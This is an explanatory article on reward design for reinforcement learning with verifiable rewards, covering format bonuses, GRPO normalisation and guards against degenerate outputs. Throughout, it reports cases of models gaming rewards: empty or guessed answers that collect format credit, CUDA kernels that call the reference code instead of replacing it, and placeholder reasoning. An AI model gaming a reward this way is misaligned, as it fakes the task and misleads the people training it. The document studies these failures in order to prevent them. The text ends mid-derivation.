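# Format bonuses and guards against degenerate outputs in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

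## How a checking program trains a language model, and why format earns credit

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems that end in a single number or coding problems that come with tests. The model writes an answer, the program scores it, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes how one group trained an open language model. An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, scores outputs with a second neural network called a reward model. *Tulu 3* kept that method's objective but replaced the reward model with a checking function, which gives a reward of a fixed amount if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

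Many designers add a smaller reward for correct formatting, and some add terms that depend on the output's length. There are good reasons for these additions, but a model can collect the extra reward without solving any problems.

### One problem, eight outputs

Suppose a dataset contains a simple arithmetic problem: "A teacher buys 7 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 19. How many are left?" The dataset stores the problem with its reference answer, 65.

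The training program puts the problem and layout instructions into a prompt, and the model writes several complete outputs for it, say eight. The outputs differ because the model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, picking each token at random according to its own probabilities. One output multiplies 7 by 12 to get 84, then subtracts 19 to get 65. Another stops at 84, and a third makes a subtraction error and gives 75.

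Each output is a paragraph or several pages of text, but the program needs a single answer to mark. The extractor is the part of the reward code that finds the final answer in the text. The verifier then compares that answer with the reference. Comparing characters would reject "65.0" when the reference is "65", so verifiers usually allow for differences in notation. *Structure Over Scale* (Kazakov and Javat, 2026), for example, tests whether the two expressions are mathematically equivalent. The result is converted into a number, the reward for that output. The optimizer then uses the reward to update the model's parameters.

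The training algorithm receives a list of rewards from the checker and does not check the answers itself, as Bay and Yearick (2026) stress in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. If the extractor picks up the wrong number, or the reward code gives credit for something silly, nothing later in the loop corrects the mistake.

### From rewards to a change in the model

The most common training algorithm for this work is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization, trained an additional model, typically of comparable size to the main one, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that model and uses as its yardstick the average reward of all the outputs sampled for the same prompt, including the one it is scoring. The set of outputs for one prompt is the group, and each output's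 advantage measures how it did against its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

For output *i* in a group of *G* outputs with rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G, the advantage is *A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − μ) / σ, where μ is the mean of the rewards and σ is the square root of their average squared distance from μ.

Suppose three of the eight pencil answers are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.484. Each right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.375) / 0.484, or about +1.29, and each wrong answer has an advantage of about −0.77.

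A positive advantage makes the model a little more likely to write the same output when given the same prompt. A negative advantage makes that output less likely, and an advantage of zero pushes it in neither direction. In *DeepSeekMath*'s basic version, every token of an output gets the same advantage, so a pointless detour in a correct solution is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem, and so are the tags around the answer. GRPO also clips its updates to limit how far each one can move the model, and some versions add a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model, but neither changes the advantage.

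The formula's result depends only on how rewards differ within a group, relative to the group's spread. Adding the same amount to every reward in the group doesn't change the result, because the mean rises by that amount too. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change it either, because the standard deviation scales by the same factor.

A group whose outputs all earn the same reward therefore provides no learning signal, because every output sits at the mean and every advantage is zero. Bay and Yearick show that, for right-or-wrong rewards, if *k* of *G* outputs are correct, the update points from the incorrect outputs towards the correct ones, and its size is proportional to √(*k*(*G* − *k*)) / *G*. For a group of eight, that factor is 0.5 when four are right, 0.33 when one is right, and 0 when none or all are. Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips the division by the standard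 deviation, also gets no signal from a group whose rewards are all equal.

### Why layout is worth paying for

The simplest reason is that the extractor needs a fixed place to read. A decent solution to the pencil problem contains the numbers 7, 12, 84, 19 and 65, and a program has no general way to identify which one is the answer. Taking the last number fails when an output ends by saying that 65 remain after 19 are given away. So the model is prompted to put its answer in a marked spot, often inside the box command of LaTeX, the typesetting language for mathematics. The reward code in *ARS-VLM* (2026), a paper on training models that handle images and text, looks for the last complete box in the output and gives 0 if there is none.

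This strictness means that a correct 65 in the wrong place gets the same reward as a wrong answer. If other outputs in the group scored higher, GRPO lowers the probability of the output containing the misplaced 65. A format bonus directly rewards the model for putting the answer in the place the extractor reads.

Designers also want to tell the reasoning apart from the answer, since a reader may want only the result and a researcher may want only the working. Reward code can use the boundary too. One reward term in *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares the length of the answer with the length of the thinking, which requires markers around both.

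Then there is the beginner. Some runs start from a base model, one that has learned to continue text but has had no training in following instructions or filling in templates. Kazakov and Javat describe the position of such a model: it has to learn the structure of the output and the reasoning together, from the reward alone. The early phase in which it solves so few problems that correctness gives almost no signal is the cold start. (Some papers use the phrase differently, for the worked examples they show a model before reinforcement learning begins.)

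At a cold start, a model can go largely unrewarded, partly because it puts correct answers in the wrong place. Suppose a model solves the pencil problem correctly one time in five but puts its answer in the required place only one time in four. If the two are independent, the extractor and verifier together credit one output in twenty, and the chance that a group of eight earns no correctness reward at all is 0.95⁸, about 66 per cent. If the model then learns only the layout, its arithmetic is no better, but one output in five now gets credit, and the chance of an all-zero group falls to 0.8⁸, about 17 per cent.

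That argument applies when the model can sometimes solve the problem. If it never can, there is no correct answer for a good layout to reveal, and the bonus rewards only the layout. *CAS* (2026), which trains a model to search for information, deliberately gives format credit to wrong answers as an intermediate signal to guide the model towards the right layout. Whether that is wise depends on what the model learns from the credit.

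### Where the pattern comes from

The best-known source of the two-part reward is *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), published in January 2025. The paper describes two models. DeepSeek trained the first, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning to a base model without first training it on worked examples. DeepSeek prompted the model to put its reasoning between think tags and its answer between answer tags.

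The reward came from two rules. The accuracy reward depended on whether the answer was correct. For a mathematics problem with a definite result, the model had to give its answer in a specified format, such as in a box, so that a rule could verify it reliably. For a programming problem, a compiler ran test cases. The model earned the format reward by putting its reasoning inside the think tags. DeepSeek said it used this reward to mark off the thought process clearly, which makes it easier to interpret and to analyse later. The paper adds the two rewards with equal weight. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version published that September, gives the same design.

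The reward formula includes a format term, although both versions state in their introductions that the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. The researchers did not constrain the content of the reasoning or reward one method of solving a problem over another. They avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen models exploit them in large training runs, raising the score without doing the task, which is known as reward hacking. Rules are harder to exploit than neural reward models, but a rule that checks only for tags is still easy to satisfy.

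The pattern remains in use, usually with a much smaller share for format. *Spatial-Interactor* (2026), on reasoning about physical space, samples eight outputs per prompt and weights the task at 0.9 and the format at 0.1. *Grounding Multimodal Reasoning with Evidence-Ablated Negatives* (2026) uses the same weights, with think tags and a boxed answer. It explains that this layout separates reasoning from answer and makes extraction more reliable, reasons that would also have fitted DeepSeek's paper. The weight is not settled, though. Zeng and colleagues set theirs at 0.5, with 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one.

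### A running example

A simple reward function of this kind will serve as the running example. The prompt asks for reasoning between think tags, then a final answer between answer tags. The extractor reads the text between the answer tags. A correct answer earns 1. An output with both pairs of tags in the right order earns a format bonus of 0.1, whatever the tags contain. Each group has eight outputs.

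Here is one possible group for the pencil problem, with a mean reward of 0.45 and a standard deviation of about 0.48.

| Output | How many | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, full layout | 2 | 1.1 | +1.36 |
| Right answer, think tags missing | 1 | 1.0 | +1.15 |
| Wrong answer, full layout | 4 | 0.1 | −0.73 |
| No answer tags, so nothing to extract | 1 | 0 | −0.94 |

In this group the format bonus works as intended. Correct formatting adds about 0.2 to an output's advantage and a right answer adds about 2.1, so formatting can't make up for a wrong answer. Wrong outputs lose probability even when their tags are perfect. This depends on the group's three right answers, which raise the mean reward and widen the spread. In an all-wrong group, where no output solves the problem, only the bonus can give outputs different rewards.

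### Outputs that are worse than wrong

A degenerate output makes no real attempt at the task. An output that answers 84 because it leaves out the subtraction is wrong but not degenerate, since it attempts the problem and a slightly better version would succeed. The three degenerate outputs below are invented, and each has both pairs of tags.

| Kind | Between the think tags | Between the answer tags |
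|---|---|---|
| Empty | (nothing) | (nothing) |
| Looping | 7 times 12 is 84, so 7 times 12 is 84, so 7 times 12 is 84, so 7 times 12 is 84 | 84 84 84 |
| Nonsensical | The boxes therefore under nineteen, and green divides the teacher. | pencil of |

The running example gives each of these outputs 0.1, the same reward as a careful solution with one mistake. The empty output also takes by far the least computation to produce. A loop may go on much longer than the one in the table, until it reaches the maximum length and the program cuts it off, which is called truncation. An output that loses its closing tags this way also loses the bonus, though only by accident.

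A guard is a rule in the reward code that overrides the other terms when it classifies an output as degenerate. In the running example, a guard might set the reward to 0 or a negative number for a degenerate output, while any other output would earn 1 for a correct answer plus 0.1 for format. The override removes any bonus, which can outweigh a penalty that is only added to the sum. Kazakov and Javat use penalties in their format term, which subtracts reward for empty reasoning, repetition and invented turns of conversation, where the model writes the user's next message as well as its own. They bound this term below the reward for accuracy to prevent reward hacking.

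Someone who wants to pay for layout without paying for any of the outputs in that table has a series of decisions to make, roughly in this order:

1. What should the reward pay when every output in a group is wrong?
2. Should the format bonus depend on layout alone, on the presence of a usable answer, or on a correct one?
3. If an attempt is enough, what will the code accept as an attempted answer?
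4. Should length affect the reward, and if so, how can it do so without paying for padding or for giving up early?
5. Which outputs should a guard catch, and what should they earn instead?
6. Which tests should the reward pass before training starts, and which measurements would show during the run that the model has found a way around it?

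## Finding out what the reward pays for when nothing is solved

Before training, a designer can list the kinds of output a model could produce without solving the problem and work out from the reward code alone what each would score. Under the running example's reward, which includes a 0.1 bonus for complete tags, the list for the pencil problem might begin like this.

| Output that doesn't solve the problem | Reward |
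|---|---|
| Careful working with one slip, full layout | 0.1 |
| No working, a guess between the answer tags | 0.1 |
| "I don't know" between the answer tags | 0.1 |
| Nothing between either pair of tags | 0.1 |
| A short loop with all its tags closed | 0.1 |
| Careful working with one slip, closing think tag missing | 0 |
| Correct working that hits the length limit before the answer | 0 |

The outputs in the last two rows contain real work, yet both earn less than the blank. Longer outputs have more chances to drop a tag or reach the length limit, so real work puts the bonus at risk. The guess has the added advantage that it will occasionally be right and earn 1.1.

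*FrameThinker* (2025) trains a model to answer questions about long videos. Before answering, the model can take actions, such as calling up particular frames. The researchers first tried a format reward about as large as the accuracy reward. Early in training, the model quickly learned to avoid actions, because an action could contain a format error and earn nothing, while a final answer without reasoning, even a random guess, earned the format reward at little risk. The researchers then dropped the format reward. They didn't need it because an invalid action already ended the attempt and ruled out an accuracy reward.

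### Why a small weight gives no protection

When a right answer earns 1, a format bonus of 0.1 is too small to do much harm in a group that contains a right answer, but it can do harm in an all-wrong group because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation.

Suppose all eight outputs are wrong, but four earn the 0.1 bonus and four earn 0. The mean is 0.05, and every reward is 0.05 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.05. The four outputs with the bonus have an advantage of +1, and the other four have −1. If the bonus were 1.0 instead, the mean and the standard deviation would both be 0.5, and the advantages would still be +1 and −1.

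The same cancellation happens for any split. If *m* of *G* wrong outputs earn a bonus *b* and the rest earn 0, then

advantage with the bonus = √((*G* − *m*) / *m*)

advantage without it = −√(*m* / (*G* − *m*))

and *b* appears in neither formula. If only one output in eight has the right layout, its advantage is √7, or about +2.65. A lone correct answer among seven wrong ones has exactly the same advantage under a reward with no format term. So GRPO reinforces the first tidy output in a hopeless group as strongly as it would reinforce the first solution to a hard problem.

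The second group below shows the effect of a single right answer. It has one right answer with full layout, three wrong answers with full layout and four outputs that earn nothing. Its rewards have a mean of 0.175 and a standard deviation of about 0.353. The last column leaves out the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does.

| Group | Outputs | Reward | Advantage | Without the division |
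|---|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong | 4 with the bonus | 0.1 | +1.00 | +0.05 |
| All wrong | 4 without it | 0 | −1.00 | −0.05 |
| One right | 1 right, with the bonus | 1.1 | +2.62 | +0.925 |
| One right | 3 wrong, with the bonus | 0.1 | −0.21 | −0.075 |
| One right | 4 wrong, without it | 0 | −0.50 | −0.175 |

With the division, good layout adds 2 units of advantage in the all-wrong group and only 0.28 in the other. The advantage of a well-formatted wrong answer also changes sign, so the answer gains probability in the first group and loses it in the second. Without the division, good layout adds 0.1 in both groups, as the designer intended.

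*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows the same loss of scale with a smaller example, in which each group has two outputs and each output's total is the sum of two rewards that are either 0 or 1. A group with totals of 0 and 1 gets the same pair of advantages as a group with totals of 0 and 2, although an output with a total of 2 has met both goals and an output with a total of 1 has met only one. Without the division, the advantages are ±0.5 for the first group and ±1.0 for the second.

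Dropping the division is an obvious remedy, but it can interfere with learning the format. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, to call outside tools in a fixed layout. Over five runs, the version without the division made similar gains in correctness but failed to converge on the format reward. Dropping the division also gives less protection than it appears to from the table, because many runs use the Adam optimizer, which scales its steps by the recent size of the gradient. If almost every group is all-wrong, a uniformly small signal can still produce steps of ordinary size.

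Liu and colleagues' method, GDPO, normalises each reward separately within the group, takes a weighted sum of the results, and then normalises that sum across the batch. With a weight of 0.1 on format, the all-wrong group has advantages of +0.1 and −0.1 before the batch normalisation, and they stay small if other groups in the batch contain right answers. If every group in the batch is all-wrong in this way, the batch normalisation scales them back up to +1 and −1.

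### When guessing beats trying

A format bonus causes trouble when guesses follow the format more reliably than serious attempts do. If every kind of output were equally likely to follow it, the bonus would do little harm, and its effect would be temporary, because it stops creating differences in reward once every output in the group earns it.

An example group contains four bare guesses, all fully formatted, and four serious attempts, two of which are missing a tag. The table gives the average advantage of each type, first when all eight outputs are wrong and then when one of the fully formatted attempts is right.

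| Group | Kind of output | Bonus 0.1 | Bonus 0.1, no division | Bonus 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong | Guesses | +0.58 | +0.025 | +0.58 |
| All wrong | Serious attempts | −0.58 | −0.025 | −0.58 |
| One right | Guesses | −0.29 | −0.10 | +0.21 |
| One right | Serious attempts | +0.29 | +0.10 | −0.21 |

With a bonus of 0.1 and the usual division by the group's standard deviation, it takes two groups with a right answer to cancel the push toward guessing from one group with none. Without the division, one group with a right answer cancels four groups that have none. If the bonus is as large as the reward for correctness, guessing is reinforced even in the group where a serious attempt succeeds, because the two attempts that lost a tag lower the average. *FrameThinker* used a bonus of about that size.

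So the weight matters only in groups that contain a right answer. The number of such groups depends on the model and the problems, which makes it hard to find a weight that is safe in general. Liu and colleagues report that when one objective is much easier than the others, the model often optimizes mainly for that one, regardless of the weights.

In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) prove a stronger result for a simplified model of training with three actions. One earns nothing. Another always earns an easy reward and is sometimes also correct. The third aims for correctness and usually succeeds. If the two rewards count equally, the easy action eventually takes over from any starting point, because a guaranteed reward is worth more than an uncertain one of the same size. In one simulation, the easy action took over even though the third action was correct about 91 per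 cent of the time and began with a probability of 0.45, against 0.05 for the easy action. The outcome was the same without the division by the standard deviation.

The proof assumes equal weights and averages out the randomness of real training, so it doesn't show what happens when correctness is weighted ten times as heavily as format. The evidence for unequal weights is experimental. Li and colleagues found that lowering the weight of the easy reward delayed the collapse in correctness but didn't prevent it, and that a weight that was safe for one model size failed for another.

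They trained Qwen3-1.7B with a reward for correctness plus an equal reward for short answers, then, in one example, asked it for the remainder when 46 to the power 925 is divided by 21. A copy trained on correctness alone reached the right answer, 4, in 205 tokens. The copy trained on both rewards wrote only eight tokens and put 1 in the answer box. The easy reward was for brevity rather than layout, but the output matches the second row of the list above, with no working and a guess in the right place.

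### Training on format alone

The clearest way to see what a format reward teaches is to train with no other reward. One experimenter did this in 2026 with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, and 100 training problems from GSM8K, a collection of school-level arithmetic word problems. The prompt asked for step-by-step working and an answer between answer tags, and each group had eight outputs. The three runs used different rewards. Accuracy in this table is the share of outputs whose last number is the right answer, even if that number is outside the answer tags.

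| Reward | Format compliance, start to end | Accuracy, start to end |
|---|---|---|
| Format only | 0.438 to 1.000 | 0.228 to 0.025 |
| Accuracy only | 0.390 to 0.062 | 0.258 to 0.335 |
| 0.7 × accuracy + 0.3 × format | 0.390 to 0.838 | 0.258 to 0.325 |

The format-only run reached a perfect format reward while the model lost almost all its ability to solve the problems. By step 20, format compliance had reached about 0.97 and accuracy had dropped to 0.060. The experimenter suggests that a saturated format reward leaves no signal to protect accuracy. That helps explain why accuracy never recovered, but most of the drop happened while the format reward was still rising.

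In the combined run, both measures rose, and accuracy ended close to where it did in the accuracy-only run. The experimenter had expected the easier reward to crowd out the harder one. The calculations above suggest a likely reason why it didn't. Under the reward's more generous marking, about 38 per cent of the untrained model's outputs were already correct. If all the problems were equally hard, only about 2 per cent of groups of eight would contain no correct output. Real problems vary in difficulty, so the true share was probably higher, but most groups still contained a correct output, which set the scale.

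The contrast shows that a format reward can destroy an ability that no other term rewards, and that a correctness term can prevent this when the model often succeeds. It doesn't show that 0.7 and 0.3 are safe weights. Each run used one random seed, so the variation between seeds is unknown. The evaluation during training used 50 problems, so the combined run gained about three correct answers and the format-only run lost about ten. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the loss than for the gain. The format-only run also used different hardware from the other two, which may be why its starting figures differ slightly.

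Other format-only runs have gone much better. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B just for producing a boxed expression raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 13.8 percentage points, about half the gain from rewarding correct answers. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) also found a significant improvement with the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, though again less than from a correctness reward. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025), format-only training matched correctness training for about 15 steps, then levelled off and barely improved after step 100.

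These results are consistent if part of the measured gain comes from putting existing answers in a form the marker can read, as in the cold-start example. *Same Answer, New Box* cites a study in which accuracy rose far more during training when the marker counted only answers in the trained format than when it was lenient. In the 0.5B experiment, the marker counted the last number anywhere in the text, so better layout could add little to measured accuracy. Model size and earlier training may also matter, since the first two results come from models specialised in mathematics.

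### A search agent with five rewards

Layout is only one of the things designers pay for on the side. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about the author's own training runs, describes an agent that answered factual questions with the help of a search tool. Its reward was a weighted sum of five terms:

- F1, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the words of the answer overlap with those of the reference answer
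- a grounding reward for answers whose words appear in the retrieved passages
- a penalty for the number of tool calls
- a penalty for repeating similar searches
- a penalty for malformed tool calls

Every term counted whether or not the answer was right, as the format bonus does in the running example.

At step 500 the agent's answers exactly matched the reference on 26.8 per cent of held-out questions, averaged over several datasets. By step 1000 this had fallen to 19.9 per cent, while the training score was about 0.50 and grounding was about 88 per cent. At step 1302 the run collapsed, with outputs growing until they hit the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, but the run collapsed again at step 1416.

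Verma concludes that the additive reward caused the collapse, not the length limit. The second collapse is evidence against the length limit, but it doesn't show that the reward was to blame. In later comparisons in the same book, a run with the plain sum declined but did not collapse, while one that rewarded only F1 did collapse. The earlier divergence between training score and accuracy is better evidence against the sum, though the book's explanation doesn't fully fit it. The book describes an agent that searched a lot to earn points for good behaviour, but its timeline shows about one search per question at step 1000, which is what a penalty on tool calls would encourage.

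This is also one author's self-reported record, and some of its results conflict. Two evaluations of a later version of the agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, give averages of 30.8 and 23.1 per cent. The 7.7-point gap, which Verma says is unresolved, is larger than the 6.9-point fall in the original run. In another chapter, Verma attributes the training score of 0.50 to an F1 reward without the other four terms. Given the rest of this section, it is plausible that accuracy fell while the score held steady, but the size of the fall is uncertain. Verma responded by making the other four terms depend on a correct answer.

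### Tasks that are too hard for the model

Outright cheating also becomes more powerful when every answer in a group is wrong. *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) trained models to write CUDA kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. Each task came with a working reference version in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. A kernel earned 0.3 if its results matched the reference, plus a score for its speed relative to the reference. An incorrect kernel earned nothing.

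In early experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model often wrote code that called the reference version instead of replacing it. Some outputs copied the reference, and others wrapped it in error-handling code or inherited its method. Baronio and colleagues explain that when a model can't write a correct kernel, the cheats are likely to be the only outputs with a positive reward, and normalisation then reinforces them disproportionately. The single-turn runs used 16 outputs per task. By the formula above, one cheat among fifteen failures has an advantage of √15, or about 3.87, whatever its score. If four of those failures were instead correct kernels with the same score as the cheat, its advantage would be about 1.48.

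These cheats passed the checker and earned full credit, which a format bonus never gives. In a group where every answer is wrong, though, partial credit has the same effect. Baronio and colleagues also tried rewarding kernels that merely compiled or ran, and the model over-optimised for those steps, producing kernels that compiled but weren't necessarily correct. Compiling, like closing the tags in the running example, is necessary for success but much easier to achieve.

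Their main remedy was to start from a more capable model, QwQ-32B, which could already write some correct kernels. This reduced the problem, but on tasks that called for merging several operations into one kernel, the model still merged the simple ones and left the operation most worth optimising to PyTorch. The researchers then gave a reward of 0 to any output that contained PyTorch's functional operators.

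The risk depends heavily on how often the model succeeds. Extending the cold-start calculation to other success rates gives these shares of groups of eight in which every response is wrong.

| Chance that one output is right | Share of groups with no right answer |
|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | 10% |
| 1 in 20 | 66% |
| 1 in 100 | 92% |

Under a pure correctness reward, all-wrong groups waste computation but do no harm. Verma reports a run on a task so hard that the reward stayed at zero for all 156 steps, and the model learned nothing. In another run, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on competition mathematics, and about 70 per cent of steps contained only all-wrong groups. Verma nearly stopped it before noticing that the model was learning steadily from the rest. Had that reward included a format bonus, even one of 0.1, the all-wrong steps would have trained layout at full strength wherever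 layouts differed within a group.

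## Choosing what the format bonus depends on

A designer can make the format bonus depend on more than tags. Three binary variables are enough to define the main options. Let *c* be 1 if the extractor finds a correct answer, *f* be 1 if the output has both pairs of tags in the right order, and *a* be 1 if the answer tags contain a usable answer, correct or not. Each is 0 otherwise.

| Design | Reward |
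|---|---|
| Unconditional bonus | *c* + 0.1 × *f* |
| Attempt-contingent bonus | *c* + 0.1 × *f* × *a* |
| Correctness-gated bonus | *c* + 0.1 × *f* × *c* |
| Format requirement | *f* × *c* |

The format requirement has no separate bonus. A right answer earns 1 inside the full layout and nothing outside it.

The running example uses a lenient extractor that requires only the answer tags, so a right answer counts as correct even when the think tags are missing.

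| Output | Unconditional | Attempt-contingent | Correctness-gated | Format requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, full layout | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Right answer, think tags missing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, full layout | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Full layout, empty answer tags | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No tags | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the extractor required the whole layout, the second row would be 0 in every column. The correctness-gated bonus would then always give 1.1 times the reward of the format requirement. Multiplying all rewards by a constant has no effect in GRPO, so the two designs would train the model identically.

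### What each design stops and leaves open

The attempt-contingent bonus differs from the unconditional one in one cell of that table, but the difference matters a lot when every answer in a group is wrong. Here are the advantages in one such group.

| Output, all wrong | How many | Unconditional | Attempt-contingent | Gated or required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful attempt, full layout | 3 | +0.58 | +1.00 | 0 |
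| Bare guess, full layout | 1 | +0.58 | +1.00 | 0 |
| Empty answer tags, full layout | 2 | +0.58 | −1.00 | 0 |
| Careful attempt, think tags missing | 2 | −1.73 | −1.00 | 0 |

The unconditional bonus makes blank answers more likely, while the attempt-contingent bonus makes them less likely. Both reinforce a bare guess as strongly as a careful attempt, and both make careful work less likely when it is missing a tag.

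Suppose that on a hard problem a serious attempt is right 3 per cent of the time and keeps the full layout 60 per cent of the time, while a bare guess is right 1 per cent of the time and always keeps the layout. Suppose also that correctness and layout are independent and that the missing tags are always think tags. With either of the bonuses that a wrong answer can earn, guessing has the higher average reward, at 0.01 + 0.10 = 0.11 compared with 0.03 + 0.06 = 0.09 for the serious attempt.

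The correctness gate reverses this, so the attempt now averages about 0.032 and the guess 0.011. A guess still earns the full 1.1 when it is right, and no format rule can prevent that, because the credit comes from the verifier.

With the format requirement, a serious attempt still earns more on average than a guess, 0.018 against 0.010. But if serious attempts kept the layout only 30 per cent of the time, they would average 0.009, less than the guess. A format requirement can therefore make guessing the better option again when long work often breaks the layout.

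The requirement also punishes right answers that lack the full layout. The group in the first pencil example has two right answers in full layout, one right answer without think tags and five outputs that are wrong or unreadable. The gated bonus gives the right answer without think tags an advantage of +1.16, while the requirement gives it −0.58, the same as the wrong answers.

Gating doesn't remove the loss of scale described earlier, but it confines it to groups where every answer is right, which is safer because only layout is left to teach. If all eight answers are right and four have the full layout, the gated bonus gives those four an advantage of +1 and the others −1, whatever the size of the bonus. *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues, 2026) points to the same benefit in Posterior-GRPO, a method for training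 models to write code. Posterior-GRPO scores the quality of the reasoning but applies that score only to successful outputs. This discourages reward hacking and gives the model something to learn from when every output succeeds.

### Formulas in published work

Plain addition, as in *DeepSeek-R1*, is common. *LMM-R1* (2025), on training models that take images as well as text, uses α × format + accuracy, where α sets how much the format matters. A 2026 example comes from Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriLogic*, who train models to decide whether a statement is true, false or unknown given some premises. Their reward for the whole response is

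λₐ × answer + λ_f × format

where λₐ and λ_f are weights.

With only three possible answers, a blind guess is right about a third of the time if the labels are equally common, so a correctness gate would be a weak guard against guessing. Chen and colleagues add rewards for parts of the reasoning. The model writes one argument for the statement, one against it, and one for why the premises might not settle it. A proof checker tests the proofs in the first two, and each argument gets its own advantage. These rewards encourage the model to do the reasoning, though they don't gate the format term.

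Other published rewards give credit for a correct answer only if the format is also correct. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) gives 0.1 for the required think and answer tags, checks the answer only if the tags are in order, and adds 1 if it is right. A right answer outside the layout therefore scores 0, less than a wrong answer inside it. This puts strong pressure on the model to adopt the layout, but it still rewards formatted guesses because the 0.1 bonus does not depend on correctness.

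*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) gives no reward for layout alone. The reward is 1 for an output judged correct and 0 otherwise. In mathematics, logic and several other areas, the prompt includes an instruction to put the answer in a box, a tag or a block of structured data. This works like a format requirement that covers only where the answer goes. Omitting the think tags does not lower the reward.

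### Logic-RL's tiers

Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) used a stricter reward in *Logic-RL*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on puzzles in which it had to work out which characters were knights, who always tell the truth, and which were knaves, who always lie. The format score is +1 if the format is correct and −1 if it isn't. The answer score is +2 for a right answer, −1.5 for a wrong one and −2 for one that is missing or unreadable. The code checks the answer only after validating the format. If a malformed output also counts as having no readable answer, its total is −3. An output in the correct format totals +3 with a right answer, −0.5 with a wrong one and −1 with a missing or unreadable one.

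| Output | Format | Answer | Total | Position between worst and best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, correct format | +1 | +2 | +3 | 1.00 |
| Wrong answer, correct format | +1 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.42 |
| No readable answer, correct format | +1 | −2 | −1 | 0.33 |
| Incorrect format | −1 | −2 | −3 | 0 |

The negative totals would have no special effect under GRPO, because adding 3 to every total leaves the advantages unchanged. Only the relative positions in the last column would matter. A well-formatted wrong answer is 42 per cent of the way from the lowest total to full marks, against about 9 per cent in the running example. Xie and colleagues used REINFORCE++ rather than GRPO, so calculations about GRPO groups don't apply exactly to their setup.

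A wrong answer scores half a point more than a missing one, which rewards the model for attempting an answer. The rest of the table is closer to a format requirement, because a right answer in the wrong layout gets the lowest total.

Xie and colleagues arrived at this scoring after several rounds of fixes. Under their early rules, the model skipped the think section, put its reasoning inside the answer tags, guessed repeatedly, and filled the think section with a copy of the question or a placeholder phrase. They then required each tag to appear exactly once and in order, with real reasoning and a readable conclusion. By their own assessment, the resulting reward is nearly unhackable.

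Training raised the model's success rate from 40 to 99 per cent on three-person puzzles and from 2 to 80 per cent on seven-person puzzles. These gains come from the whole training method, so they don't isolate the effect of the scoring. They do show that a strict reward can work when the training set includes problems that the model can already solve, such as the easy puzzles here.

Strictness also caused a problem with another model tested, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which kept writing Python code blocks that broke the required format. Removing the system prompt and penalising some markdown styles did not fully stop this.

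### Verma's gradual gate

After the search agent's accuracy fell, Verma put the four behavioural terms of its reward behind a gate:

reward = F1 + F1 × sigmoid(F1) × other terms

F1 is again the word-overlap score. The sigmoid is 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as *x* increases. The other terms are the weighted grounding reward minus the three weighted penalties. The last two columns below assume these terms add up to 0.2 or −0.2.

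| F1 | Gate | Reward if the other terms total +0.2 | Reward if they total −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.311 | 0.562 | 0.438 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 1.146 | 0.854 |

Multiplying by F1 closes the gate on wrong answers, and the sigmoid contributes little. The sigmoid rises only from 0.5 at F1 = 0 to 0.731 at F1 = 1, so the gate always lies between half and about three quarters of F1. Multiplying the other terms by 0.6 × F1 would give a similar reward.

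The gate also cancels penalties. An answer with no overlap receives 0 whether the agent ran one sensible search or twenty repeated ones, so the penalties don't discourage waste when the agent fails. For a format reward, it is safer to gate the bonuses and leave the penalties for degenerate outputs outside the gate. Any penalties inside the gate need a limit, because a perfect answer would score lower than a wrong one if the other terms fell below about −1.37.

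Verma argues that the gate has to be smooth. On this account a hard gate, which switches from 0 to 1 at some threshold, makes the updates unstable near the threshold and gives an almost-right answer no gradient, while a smooth gate keeps the reward differentiable. The first part of this misdescribes how the training works. The quantity being maximised is the average reward over everything the model might write:

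*J*(θ) = Σ π(*y*) × *R*(*y*)

Here π(*y*) is the probability that the model, with parameters θ, writes output *y*, and *R*(*y*) is that output's reward. Its gradient is

∇*J*(θ) = Σ π(*y*) × *R*(*y*) × ∇log π(*y*)

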